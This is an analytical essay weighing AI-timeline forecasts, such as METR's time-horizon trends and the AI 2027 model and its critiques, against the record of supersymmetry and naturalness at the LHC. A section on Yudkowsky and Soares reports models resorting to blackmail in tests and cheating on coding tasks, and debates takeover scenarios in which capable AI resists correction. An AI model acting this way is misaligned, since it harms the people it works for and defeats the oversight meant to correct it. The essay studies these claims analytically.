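| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 42% |
| 2012 | 14 years | 13% | 26% |

Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. There is a case for 2012, when deep learning took off, and also for 2023, because his rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape and METR's doubling time is shorter for models released since then. His best reply is that the trend is more likely than not to last another two years whichever date we choose. That doesn't hold over five years, so the rule supports a forecast for 2028 much better than one for 2031. The trend could also end by accelerating again, so the 40% isn't the chance of a slowdown.

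A trend can also continue after it stops measuring what matters. The UN's accurate forecasts of world population would have misled someone planning schools in Europe, where the UN often expected too many children. Similarly, time horizons could keep doubling on software tasks with clear goals while AI systems improved much more slowly at work that depends on colleagues and changing instructions. Quick feedback would not reveal the problem, because every new model would still fit the trend. The best reply is that this limits what we can conclude from the trend but does not make its own forecasts less accurate. Researchers can measure the other kinds of work to see whether they have a trend too. The failure to find superpartners is not evidence about how progress on software tasks relates to progress on other work.

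## The case for discounting only the untested steps of a forecast

A forecast that AI will transform society by a given year relies on a chain of inferences. More computing power lowers a model's training loss. A lower loss raises its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and higher scores go with success at longer tasks. Systems that can do long enough tasks automate AI research, and automated research changes society. On the middle view, confidence in each step should depend on how well that step has been tested. Scaling laws have held up in their own tests, so the failure of supersymmetry is no reason to doubt them. But they cover only the first step, so their success doesn't justify believing a date for general intelligence.

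| Step | How to test it | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power to training loss | Train a larger model and compare its loss with the formula's prediction | Many |
| Training loss to benchmark scores | Compare the scores of models with known losses | Many, with less regular results |
| Benchmark scores to task length | Time people on tasks, then give AI systems the same tasks | Several years of results, mostly for software |
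| Task length to automated research | Measure how much AI speeds up work inside AI companies | A few estimates, which disagree widely |
| Automated research to social effects | Compare forecasts about jobs and output with what happens | Almost none on the scale that forecasters have in mind |

Sarma and colleagues also think that scaling laws and trends in computing power have predictive value, and they separate what AI can do from whether anyone deploys it and how society changes as a result. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to use the machines, was 2116. Loss curves can't be used to check whether this 69-year gap is right.

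The weak steps largely determine how much to trust the whole chain. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of each of the first three steps and 60% sure of each of the last two. If the steps are independent, the whole chain has a 31% chance of holding. Perfect evidence for the first three would raise that only to 36%. (Real steps are rarely independent, so the sum is only a rough guide.)

### The model behind "AI 2027"

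The best-known forecast of this kind is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their medians were somewhat later. The dates draw on a model in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) that predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

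The simpler version of the model leaves out training loss and starts from METR's time horizons, at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, is open about the trend's appeal. Its *Beyond The Last Horizon* calls a nice straight line "a great place for a forecast to start".

Two of the model's inputs come from measurements. The best public system in early 2025 could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. METR's horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019, and about every 3.5 months since 2024, though few data points supported the faster rate. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, a judgement about how to weigh the two rates.

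They also had to judge what time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of human work. Lifland chose ten years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. He thought six months would be enough on real work, but raised the figure because METR's tasks are easier to specify and score than most real work.

Finally, they had to assume a shape for the curve. Lifland gave a 45% chance to steady doubling, 45% to a "superexponential" curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% longer. Jurkovic's figures were similar.

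A short calculation shows how much these judgements matter. With steady doubling, *n* doublings take 4.5*n* months. On the superexponential curve they take

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.

At 2,000 working hours a year, 15 minutes has to double about 10 times to reach 1.5 months and about 16 times to reach ten years.

| Shape of the curve | Time to reach 1.5 months | Time to reach 10 years |
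|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 2.4 years | 3.1 years |
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 3.7 years | 6.1 years |
| Each doubling takes 10% more time | 5.9 years | 14 years |

All six answers use the same measurements and leave out the model's later adjustments, including one for AI speeding up its own development, but they show that most of the disagreement comes from the threshold and the shape.

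On the superexponential curve, the total time never exceeds 45 months, however large *n* becomes. If the curve starts in March 2025, the horizon becomes infinite by the end of 2028, so even a forecaster who required a horizon of a million years would get a date before 2029.

### The physicist's critique and the reply

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as "titotal" posted a long critique of the model on the Effective Altruism Forum. The main complaint was that the model had neither a strong conceptual justification nor a successful test against existing data, so nobody should base life decisions on it. According to titotal, the superexponential curve had far too much weight. When run backwards from 2025, the model did not match METR's earlier horizons or plausible estimates of how much AI had already sped up research. Other curves fitted the same data about as well and gave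 dates ranging from within a year to never.

The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. The most important was a bug in the estimate of how much AI speeds up AI progress. If the speedup is 1.1-fold today and 8.5-fold when the superhuman coder arrives, the model should have given 1.87-fold at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06-fold. Fixing this made the median date nine months later. This and other corrections, some prompted by a second critic, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The superexponential curve then fitted the past much better, but the forecasters admitted this was luck, because they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

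They did not accept that the model was useless, because they think a rough model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for example, has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work. That is a good defence of building the model, but the ten-year threshold is still a guess.

They also defended the curve. METR measures horizons by how long tasks take people, so an AI system that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. Steady doubling never reaches infinity, so growth must become faster than exponential at some point. They added that very long tasks share more skills than short ones do, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 should require less new ability than going from one minute to two. Lifland now thinks 45% was too low.

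If anyone builds such a system, the first argument shows that the curve must bend upwards. But it doesn't show when the bend begins or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the one before, whereas naturalness at least gave experimenters a range of masses to search. If each doubling took 2% less time, reaching the ten-year threshold would take 5.3 years instead of 3.1.

The data are also inconclusive. One of the model's developers told the researcher Jacob Hilton, in a reply on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, that the superexponential option rested mainly on conceptual reasons and that current evidence "doesn't distinguish much between the two hypotheses". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* fitted several curves to past results and compared their predictions with held-back data. Three of four measures had sped up, and two separate straight lines predicted them best. That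 looks more like a single jump to a faster rate than continuing acceleration, although it is little evidence about tasks that take months or years.

### How the dates moved

The group replaced its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) warned that only some of the new model's inputs rested on data and that the rest were "intuitive guesses". The group also changed the milestones. A company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This requirement is slightly weaker than the one for a superhuman coder. A Superhuman AI Researcher, which comes later, can also choose research directions and interpret experiments as well as the best human researcher, so the company no longer needs human researchers.

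| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2028 (Jurkovic) and 2030 (Lifland) |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Median of mid 2032 (Lifland) |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid 2028, previously late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely to arrive in 2027 (all the forecasters) |

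The December model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had. Its developers said that improvements to the modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had. A reader who saw only the dates might have thought that AI progress had slowed.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median then moved more than a year earlier. By November, the forecasters expected the more demanding milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, before the date Kokotajlo had given in April for the Automated Coder.

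Between those two forecasts, the group changed its method in a way that supports the middle view. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They now preferred extrapolating coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. This removes a guess from the forecast by measuring something closer to the result they want to predict.

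People disagree about the present uplift. Anthropic's employees put it at about 4-fold in an April 2026 survey. A METR study found between 1.04-fold and 1.2-fold, which METR considers too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo assumed 2-fold. In the simplest version of the method, the excess over 1 doubles every five months until the uplift reaches 20-fold. Starting from 2-fold in August 2026, that happens in about May 2028. Starting from 4-fold gives September 2027, and starting from 1.2-fold gives May 2029. Better measurements could settle this disagreement, but no one can say the same about the ten-year threshold.

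Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolations from time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue all gave nearly the same date. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but might still have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

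The scenario's record also fits the middle view, at least until the autumn of 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised to about 75%. The blog Second Thoughts noted that the uplift from AI had reached only 17% of the prediction, while benchmark scores and data-centre construction had kept the average up. (Part of the shortfall arose because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the uplift at the scenario's starting date.) The forecast had done much worse on the uplift, which had only a few conflicting estimates behind it, than on its quantitative measures as a whole.

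### The November update

METR then spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, using internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That put the acceleration five months ahead of "AI 2027". In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

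The figure of 1.7 combines a measurement with a guess. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8 for the measured acceleration and reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests produce values from 1.1 to 2.9. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the explanation, but the public version of its study omits the evidence. If the true acceleration were 1.5 and AI were responsible for half of the increase, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.25.

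Lifland and colleagues got a new date by keeping their existing model and looking only at the simulated futures in which the acceleration had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those futures was February 2027, while simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid 2028. The model had given this acceleration less than a 4% chance, which is evidence that something in the model is wrong, and selecting the few runs that match the result doesn't fix it. The forecasters looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion. The acceleration is a good reason to expect the milestone earlier than they did in August, but the February 2027 date depends much more on the model that had just failed.

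We will soon learn whether these forecasts were right, unless AI companies deliberately slow down. The forecasts assume no such slowdown, so one would leave them untested.

### "Biological Anchors" and the missing speed of progress

Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report shows how one bad input can make a tidy model's forecast wrong. The forecast date depended on the brain's computing capacity and on algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Cotra assumed that this requirement would halve every two to three years. Halving every two and a half years cuts it by a factor of 16 over a decade, while halving every year cuts it by a factor of about 1,000. Progress was much faster than Cotra assumed, so the median of about 2050 was too late even by the report's own reasoning.

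Tom Davidson's later model, which also took its requirement from the brain, had the same trouble. It originally predicted general intelligence in 2040. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, updating it for the faster growth in computing power and algorithms since then gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. An Astral Codex Ten discussion of Cotra's report included the comment that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

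The error made the forecast too cautious, so a reader who distrusted Cotra's model and added ten years to its date would have made the forecast worse. An untested input is a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions. The roboticist Hans Moravec also reasoned from the brain's computing power. He first predicted human-level AI by 2010, then eleven years later predicted it by 2040. The AI Futures forecasters still think this approach has a surprisingly good record, because around 2000 Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used it to predict general intelligence in the late 2020s. Those predictions look more plausible than they once did, but they remain untested.

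### Forecasts that rest on theory alone

Some forecasts don't start from a trend. In their 2025 book "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies", Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI systems trained by anything like today's methods will have goals alien to ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. They compare training to evolution, arguing that nobody can predict what a trained system will want, just as nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would enjoy ice cream.

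Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that this theory makes no testable predictions about systems weaker than a superintelligence. (They co-founded Mechanize, an AI company, and write that their critics expect its work to destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral.) They also reject the comparison with evolution. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing that an animal learns during its life, while training adjusts every connection in a network directly. They think training is more like the upbringing of a child, who will very probably condemn lending at interest if raised where everyone condemns it.

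Yudkowsky and Soares do cite some evidence, including models that resorted to blackmail in tests, cheated on coding tasks or praised Hitler. They say these cases look just like what their theory predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail, cheating and antisemitism are all human behaviour, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better. If both theories can explain the same cases this easily, the cases are weak evidence for either one over the other.

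Yudkowsky and Soares think the usual good behaviour of chatbots shows little about their goals, because developers repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could dismiss any good behaviour this way, including that of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office and might be planning to poison everyone. But we have long experience of colleagues and none of superintelligent machines. Suppose today's chatbots had a 90% chance of behaving well if the theory of alien goals were true, and a 98% chance if its rival were. Seeing them behave well would then be weak evidence against the theory, lowering an undecided reader's confidence in it from 50% to about 48%.

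A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay made the best case for arguments of this kind. The commenter wrote that many of the dangerous behaviours may appear only in very capable systems, so the arguments have to be logical instead of empirical, and it is silly to answer them by pointing out that they lack empirical evidence. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the lack of evidence as a refutation. But logic only shows what follows from the premises. Two of the premises, that training produces alien goals and that these goals survive as systems become more capable, are claims about how training works, and researchers can test at least the first on existing systems.

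The hardest step to test is whether developers will have the chance to correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can try out their methods only on systems too weak to resist correction, yet the methods must work the first time on a system strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which systems resemble Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. They point out that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because developers kept finding and fixing problems. But that record comes from systems that couldn't seriously resist being fixed. Extending it to systems that could is also an untested step, so a reader who discounts the prediction of doom for relying on such steps should discount this reassurance too.

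## What supersymmetry and naturalness predicted, and what was found

Physicists used naturalness and a calculation about the Higgs boson to work out a range of masses to search at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), so we can compare this part of the physics record with data.

### The hierarchy problem

Particle physicists measure mass in gigaelectronvolts (GeV), a unit slightly larger than the mass of a proton, and in teraelectronvolts (TeV), each equal to 1,000 GeV. The Higgs boson weighs 125 GeV. In quantum theory, a particle's measured mass is the sum of a starting value, which the theory does not specify, and corrections from other particles that briefly appear and vanish around it. For particles with spin, the corrections amount to a few per cent. The Higgs boson has no spin, and nothing in the standard model keeps its corrections small.

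The largest correction comes from the top quark, the heaviest known particle. Grinbaum (2008), in *On the eve of the LHC*, gives a formula for it that is equivalent to

correction to (Higgs mass)² ≈ (3λ²/4π²) × Λ²

Here λ, which is close to 1, is the strength of the top quark's interaction with the Higgs boson, and Λ is the highest energy at which the standard model still holds. If Λ is 450 GeV, the correction is about as large as the observed value, 125². If Λ is 10 TeV, it is nearly 500 times as large. At about 10¹⁹ GeV, where gravity becomes important and the standard model must fail, it is about 5 × 10³² times as large, and the starting value has to cancel it to more than thirty digits. (Comparing masses instead of their squares roughly halves the number of digits, which is one reason why accounts of the problem give different figures.)

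This is the hierarchy problem, named after the huge gap between the Higgs mass and the energies at which gravity matters. The complaint is only that the theory's starting value is unnatural. Mättig and Stöltzner (2018) point out in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* that the theory is consistent once a physicist has fixed that value.

Supersymmetry removes most of the correction. Fermions and bosons contribute to it with opposite signs. The top quark is a fermion, and its superpartner, the top squark, is a boson that interacts with the Higgs boson equally strongly, so the terms that grow with Λ² cancel. If the two particles had the same mass, nothing would remain, but experimenters would have found such a light top squark long ago. If the top squark has a larger mass *m*, the remainder is roughly

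(3λ²/2π²) × *m*² × ln(Λ/*m*)

where Λ now stands for the energy at which the superpartners get their masses. With Λ at 100 TeV, top squarks of 500 GeV leave a remainder 13 times the observed value. For top squarks of 1 TeV it is 45 times, and for 2 TeV about 150 times. A physicist who was willing to accept a cancellation of one part in 20 would therefore expect top squarks below about 640 GeV. The LHC can make particles of up to a few TeV, so it looked like the right machine to find them.

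### How much fine-tuning is too much?

In 1988 the physicists Riccardo Barbieri and Gian Giudice popularised a way to put a number on such cancellations. Their measure uses the mass of the Z boson, a carrier of the weak force, because it has the same origin as the Higgs mass. For each parameter *p* of a theory, they calculate

|∂ ln m_Z² / ∂ ln *p*|

and take the largest result, usually written Δ. In words, Δ is the percentage by which m_Z² changes when a parameter changes by 1%.

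The minimal supersymmetric model, the version with the fewest new particles, provides a simple case. In it, to a good approximation,

m_Z²/2 = A − μ²

where A depends on the other superpartners and μ sets the mass of the higgsino, the superpartner of the Higgs boson. The left-hand side is about 4,160 GeV². Raising μ² by 1% changes the right-hand side by 1% of μ², so Δ for this parameter is μ²/(m_Z²/2). If μ is 200 GeV, Δ is 40,000/4,160, or about 10. If μ is 1 TeV, Δ is about 240, and A has to match μ² to within half a per cent. Physicists call this the electroweak measure. Applying Barbieri and Giudice's original measure to the parameters of a theory at very high energies can give much larger values.

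The theory doesn't fix how large Δ may be, and the choice makes a big difference to the prediction:

| Largest Δ that a physicist accepts | Heaviest acceptable higgsino |
|---|---|
| 10 | 204 GeV |
| 30 | 353 GeV |
| 100 | 645 GeV |
| 1,000 | 2,040 GeV |

Mättig and Stöltzner note that physicists have not clearly defined where a theory becomes unnatural. The choice of variable also matters, since using μ instead of μ² doubles every value of Δ. *Naturalness as a reasonable scientific principle in fundamental physics* (Dijkstra 2018) lists the proton's mass as a failure of the measure. That mass depends very steeply on the strength of the strong force at high energies, which gives it a Δ of around 40, yet physicists think they understand why protons are light.

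The threshold had also begun to move before the LHC started. According to Grinbaum, searches at LEP, the previous collider at CERN, had left the minimal model with a tuning of 1% to 5%, or a Δ of 20 to 100. Anyone who had started with a threshold of 10 had to raise it or give up the model.

### What physicists expected

Grinbaum wrote in June 2008 that if supersymmetry solved the hierarchy problem, squarks and gluinos, the superpartners of quarks and of the gluons that bind them, should weigh no more than 3 TeV. A timeline adapted from the physicist Abraham Seiden put the discovery of supersymmetry in 2009 if these particles weighed about 1 TeV, and in 2017 if they weighed 3 TeV. An accident delayed the collider and pushed the early dates back by more than a year.

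Giudice had also said in advance what would count as failure, more clearly than most people who rely on beauty do. He wrote that if the LHC found no new phenomena linked to the TeV scale, "the naturalness criterion would fail".

Grinbaum forecast that physicists would respond to failed searches by changing supersymmetry's parameters, as they had done with LEP. Grinbaum also forecast that their fascination with the theory might be gone within two or three years if neither a superpartner nor a light Higgs boson appeared by the end of 2010.

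Mättig and Stöltzner wrote to about 15,000 particle physicists in August 2011, after early searches had found nothing at masses up to about 1 TeV, and again in September 2012, after the discovery of the Higgs boson. They received 1,435 and 903 replies. In 2011 they asked which model would best explain any new physics at the LHC, and 23% of theorists and 24% of experimenters chose supersymmetry. Another 28% expected "something totally unexpected". A year later, 25% of theorists and 24% of experimenters chose supersymmetry. These answers don't show how probable the physicists thought supersymmetry was, but they fit poorly with the report that most of the field thought it "must be true".

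The surveys also provide rare figures on the influence of beauty. In 2011 the physicists named the criterion that had mattered most when they chose their preferred model:

| Criterion | Theorists | Experimenters |
|---|---|---|
| Elegance | 22% | 18% |
| Solving the naturalness problem | 21% | 17% |
| Simplicity | 16% | 20% |
| Better fit to data | under 10% | under 10% |
| Specific predictions | under 10% | under 10% |
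| A candidate for dark matter | under 10% | under 10% |

More than half of each group chose one of the first three. Only about a tenth of the physicists replied, and they were choosing among models that no experiment had confirmed, so data could not have guided them much. Even so, the survey is better evidence that taste affected the field's preferences than a handful of quotations would be.

### Searches at the LHC

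The collider's two general-purpose experiments, ATLAS and CMS, have not found a superpartner. They publish exclusions at 95% confidence, which roughly means a search would have missed a particle of an excluded mass less than 5% of the time.

Each exclusion depends on assumptions about how the particle decays. Most searches assume R-parity, a rule under which superpartners appear and disappear only in pairs. The lightest superpartner then cannot decay. It leaves the detector unseen, and experimenters look for the momentum it carries away. Most searches also use a simplified model in which only a few superpartners are light enough to matter and they decay in one or two ways.

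The highest limits are for gluinos and squarks, which proton collisions would produce in the largest numbers. ATLAS's *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025) excluded gluinos below 2.25 TeV and squarks up to 1.7 TeV. The search assumed R-parity and decays that produce tau leptons, heavy relatives of the electron. Without R-parity, the lightest superpartner also decays, so much less momentum may go missing. CMS's *Search for new physics using single-lepton events with high multiplicities of jets* (2026) gives a limit of 1.89 TeV for one such case, in which each gluino decays into a top, a bottom and a strange quark.

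In November 2026, CMS published *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production*, which looked for an excess of collisions that produced two oppositely charged electrons or muons and found none. It excluded sleptons, the superpartners of electrons and similar particles, up to 700 GeV if the lightest superpartner has no mass. It also excluded charginos, which are mixtures of the superpartners of the W boson and of charged Higgs particles, up to 1,120 GeV. The limit for top squarks was only 500 to 540 GeV, but this is for a difficult case in which the top squark is not much heavier than the lightest superpartner.

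A heavy lightest superpartner can weaken the limits much more. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed earlier searches in *Probing LZ-Motivated TeV Higgsino Dark Matter through Heavier Sparticles at LHC*, assuming that the lightest superpartner is a higgsino of 1.1 TeV. The searches still excluded gluinos below about 2.2 TeV. But they did not exclude squarks of 1.2 TeV, well below the ATLAS limit of 1.7 TeV, because these squarks would release too little energy when they decayed.

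Higgsinos are the superpartners most directly connected with naturalness, since μ sets their mass, but the limits on them are the weakest. The collider would make few of them. They also come as a group of one charged and two neutral particles with nearly equal masses, so their decays leave only faint traces. How far a search can reach depends on the gaps between these masses:

- ATLAS excluded charged higgsinos below 126 GeV for gaps of 0.3 to 2 GeV, in *Search for higgsinos in compressed mass spectra using low-momentum tracks* (2025).
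- CMS reached about 140 GeV in a search covering gaps of 0.6 to 50 GeV, according to *Searches in CMS for New Physics in Final States with Leptons* (2026).
- Another CMS analysis reached 195 GeV for very small gaps, according to *Supersymmetry searches at ATLAS and CMS* (2025).
- The highest figure in *Search for Higgsinos in final states with low-momentum lepton-track pairs* (2025) is 205 GeV, for a gap of 7.5 GeV.

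These masses correspond to Δ values of about 4 to 10 on the electroweak measure. If a Δ of 30 is acceptable, a higgsino could still exist at 300 GeV, so the higgsino searches don't refute naturalness by themselves. Searches for gluinos and top squarks, which affect the Higgs mass through quantum corrections, provide stronger evidence against it.

*Supersymmetry searches at ATLAS and CMS* also mentions a mild excess in an ATLAS search for sleptons, which made the exclusion weaker than the experimenters had expected. A few such excesses are normal. In twenty independent searches with no real signal, the chance that at least one shows an upward fluctuation of two standard deviations or more is about 37%.

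### Searches for dark matter

R-parity offered another way to test supersymmetry. If the lightest superpartner is stable and electrically neutral, it could be a WIMP (weakly interacting massive particle), long a leading candidate for dark matter. Experimenters use underground detectors to look for occasional collisions between WIMPs and atomic nuclei. These experiments have excluded large regions of the possible masses and interaction strengths for the simplest kind of WIMP, as *A possible interpretation of the LUX-ZEPLIN recoil event in the 2HD+a scenario* (2026) notes.

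The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment (LZ) uses a 10-ton tank of liquid xenon, nearly a mile underground in South Dakota, to search for dark matter. In a search for light dark matter, Akerib et al. (2025) found no sign of particles between 3 and 9 GeV. Most of the candidates that supersymmetry suggested are heavier, so this result has little bearing on them.

In September 2026 the LZ team announced that a second analysis, which looked for collisions of higher energy, had found a single event that the team had great difficulty explaining by known causes. According to Brown University's *LZ experiment sees surprising result in search for dark matter* (2026), the event's significance is 2.6 standard deviations, which means ordinary background would produce something this unusual about 0.5% of the time. Physicists require five standard deviations for a discovery. "We are not claiming to have seen dark matter,"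 said Rick Gaitskell, the experiment's spokesperson. *Dark Matter at the Kinematic Edge* (2026), which explores several possible explanations, also states that the event is not evidence for dark matter.

Theorists have nevertheless proposed dozens of explanations, including a higgsino. *Higgsino dark matter compatible with the LUX-ZEPLIN high-energy nuclear-recoil event* (2026) defends the higgsino explanation, which has the advantage of predicting a mass. If higgsinos make up all dark matter, and the early universe produced them in the usual way, they should weigh about 1.1 TeV.

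Data from IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice, also constrain the higgsino idea. Higgsinos captured by the Sun would annihilate and produce neutrinos, and Wang and colleagues report that ten years of IceCube data disfavour the simplest version of the idea. A more complicated version survives, but it adds fast-moving dark matter from a neighbouring galaxy and requires superpartner masses that happen to make two contributions cancel.

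Confirming this higgsino would vindicate supersymmetry but not naturalness. A mass of 1.1 TeV gives a fine-tuning measure Δ of about 290, and the version that IceCube's data haven't ruled out needs an extra cancellation of the kind that naturalness was supposed to avoid.

### Refuted and untested claims

| Claim | State |
|---|---|
| Gluinos weigh about 1 TeV | Refuted for the decays that experimenters have searched for |
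| Squarks weigh about 1 TeV | Refuted if the lightest superpartner is much lighter |
| Gluinos weigh between 2.3 and 3 TeV | Untested |
| Higgsinos weigh less than about 125 GeV | Refuted for most mass gaps |
| Higgsinos weigh between about 205 GeV and 1.1 TeV | Mostly untested |
| Superpartners exist at energies far beyond the LHC | Untested |

The top of Grinbaum's range is still open nine years after the latest date the timeline gave for an answer, and it will probably stay open for a long time. Wang and colleagues estimate that a planned LHC upgrade, which would collect about twenty times as much data as the searches they reanalysed, could exclude gluinos up to about 2.5 or 2.6 TeV. Testing for a 1.1 TeV higgsino might require a new collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

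The failed searches still count as evidence against gluinos, even though part of the mass range is untested. Suppose a physicist in 2008 was 70% sure that gluinos existed somewhere between 0.4 and 3 TeV, and thought every mass in that range equally likely. Excluding everything below 2.25 TeV removes 71% of the range, so the physicist should now be about 40% sure. A believer in naturalness should have lost more confidence, because naturalness favoured lighter gluinos.

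Few physicists seem to have treated the limits this way. In *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector*, Greco (2026) still introduces supersymmetry as a source of "elegant solutions" and adds that rising limits on the classical models make other versions "increasingly interesting". Grinbaum's forecast about changing the theory was right.

### What supersymmetry got right

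One risky prediction of the minimal supersymmetric model came true. The standard model alone allowed a Higgs boson as heavy as 800 GeV, but the supersymmetric model required one lighter than about 135 GeV (published figures range from 130 to 140, depending on the assumptions). Grinbaum called this a "no-lose theorem", because the LHC was certain to find the model's lightest Higgs boson if it existed. In 2012 ATLAS and CMS found a Higgs boson at 125 GeV.

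This success is modest evidence for the minimal model. Earlier measurements had already indicated that a standard-model Higgs boson would weigh between about 114 and 157 GeV. If every mass in that range was equally likely, a standard-model Higgs had a 49% chance of weighing less than 135 GeV. The discovery therefore roughly doubles the odds of the minimal model relative to the standard model alone.

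It also made the model less natural. Before quantum corrections, the lightest Higgs boson in the minimal model can't weigh more than the Z boson, at 91 GeV. The corrections have to supply the remaining 47% of the squared mass. They come mostly from top squarks and grow only with the logarithm of the top squarks' mass. The top squarks therefore have to be heavy, typically more than 1 TeV, or mix with each other in a special way, and either option increases the fine-tuning.

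Another success concerns the strengths of the electromagnetic, weak and strong forces, which change with energy. Many physicists suspect that the strengths become equal at some very high energy and that the three forces are aspects of a single force. Plotting the inverse of each strength against the logarithm of the energy gives three nearly straight lines, whose slopes depend on which particles exist. The lines meet at one point only if the gaps between them today are proportional to the differences between their slopes. The gap between the weak and strong lines is 0.72 times the gap between the electromagnetic and weak lines. (The "electromagnetic" line is really that of hypercharge, a closely related force.) For the lines to meet, this ratio would have to be 0.53 in the standard model and 0.71 in the minimal supersymmetric model.

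The match is impressive because nobody invented superpartners to produce it. More exact calculations leave a small mismatch, which theorists can explain with unknown particles at very high energies. The match also changes little if the superpartners are several times heavier than physicists hoped, so the LHC's failure to find them hardly affects it. But it supports supersymmetry only if the forces do unify. No experiment has confirmed that they do, and the idea is itself attractive largely because it is simple.

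### Was naturalness a matter of taste?

Critics describe naturalness as an aesthetic preference. Grinbaum found that physicists rarely justified it except as a "question of aesthetics", and called using beauty as a guide before a test "logically unsound". *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Aesthetics in Particle Physics* (Branahl, 2024) leaves naturalness mostly to other writers, but makes a similar complaint that physicists keep changing what they mean by simplicity, symmetry, elegance and inevitability. Supersymmetry is simple if we count principles, because it adds only one symmetry, but not if we count particles or free parameters, which can number up to 105. With such flexible definitions, a theorist can nearly always find a sense in which a favourite theory is simple.

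Dijkstra defends naturalness as a reasoned expectation that what happens at large distances generally doesn't depend on the exact details of what happens at much smaller ones. An engineer can design a bridge without knowing about quarks, and a chemist doesn't need a theory of quantum gravity. A Higgs mass that depends on the thirtieth digit of a number from the highest energies would break this pattern. Dijkstra accepts that formal measures of naturalness, such as Barbieri and Giudice's, are somewhat arbitrary, but argues that the principle behind them isn't.

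Naturalness gave physicists a reason to look near 1 TeV, which a mere preference for pretty equations would not have done. The principle also had some earlier successes, including a prediction about the charm quark.

But some physicists evidently treated naturalness as a taste rather than an argument, as Dijkstra does not. In interviews with Mättig and Stöltzner, a theorist traced the concern with naturalness to the conviction that scientific progress is "always driven by an aesthetic judgement", and an experimenter called it "a matter of taste". A third physicist was closer to Dijkstra's view, and found the case for supersymmetry convincing precisely because superpartners could control the quantum corrections.

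The reasoned version of the naturalness argument also has a mixed record. In 1970 Kenneth Wilson, who later won a Nobel Prize for explaining how physics at different scales is connected, argued that particles without spin could not carry the weak force, because nothing would protect their masses from large corrections. Similar doubts about the Higgs boson, which has no spin, lasted for decades. In 2004 Wilson wrote that the claim that such particles were unlikely to be found at accessible energies "makes no sense". Physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012.

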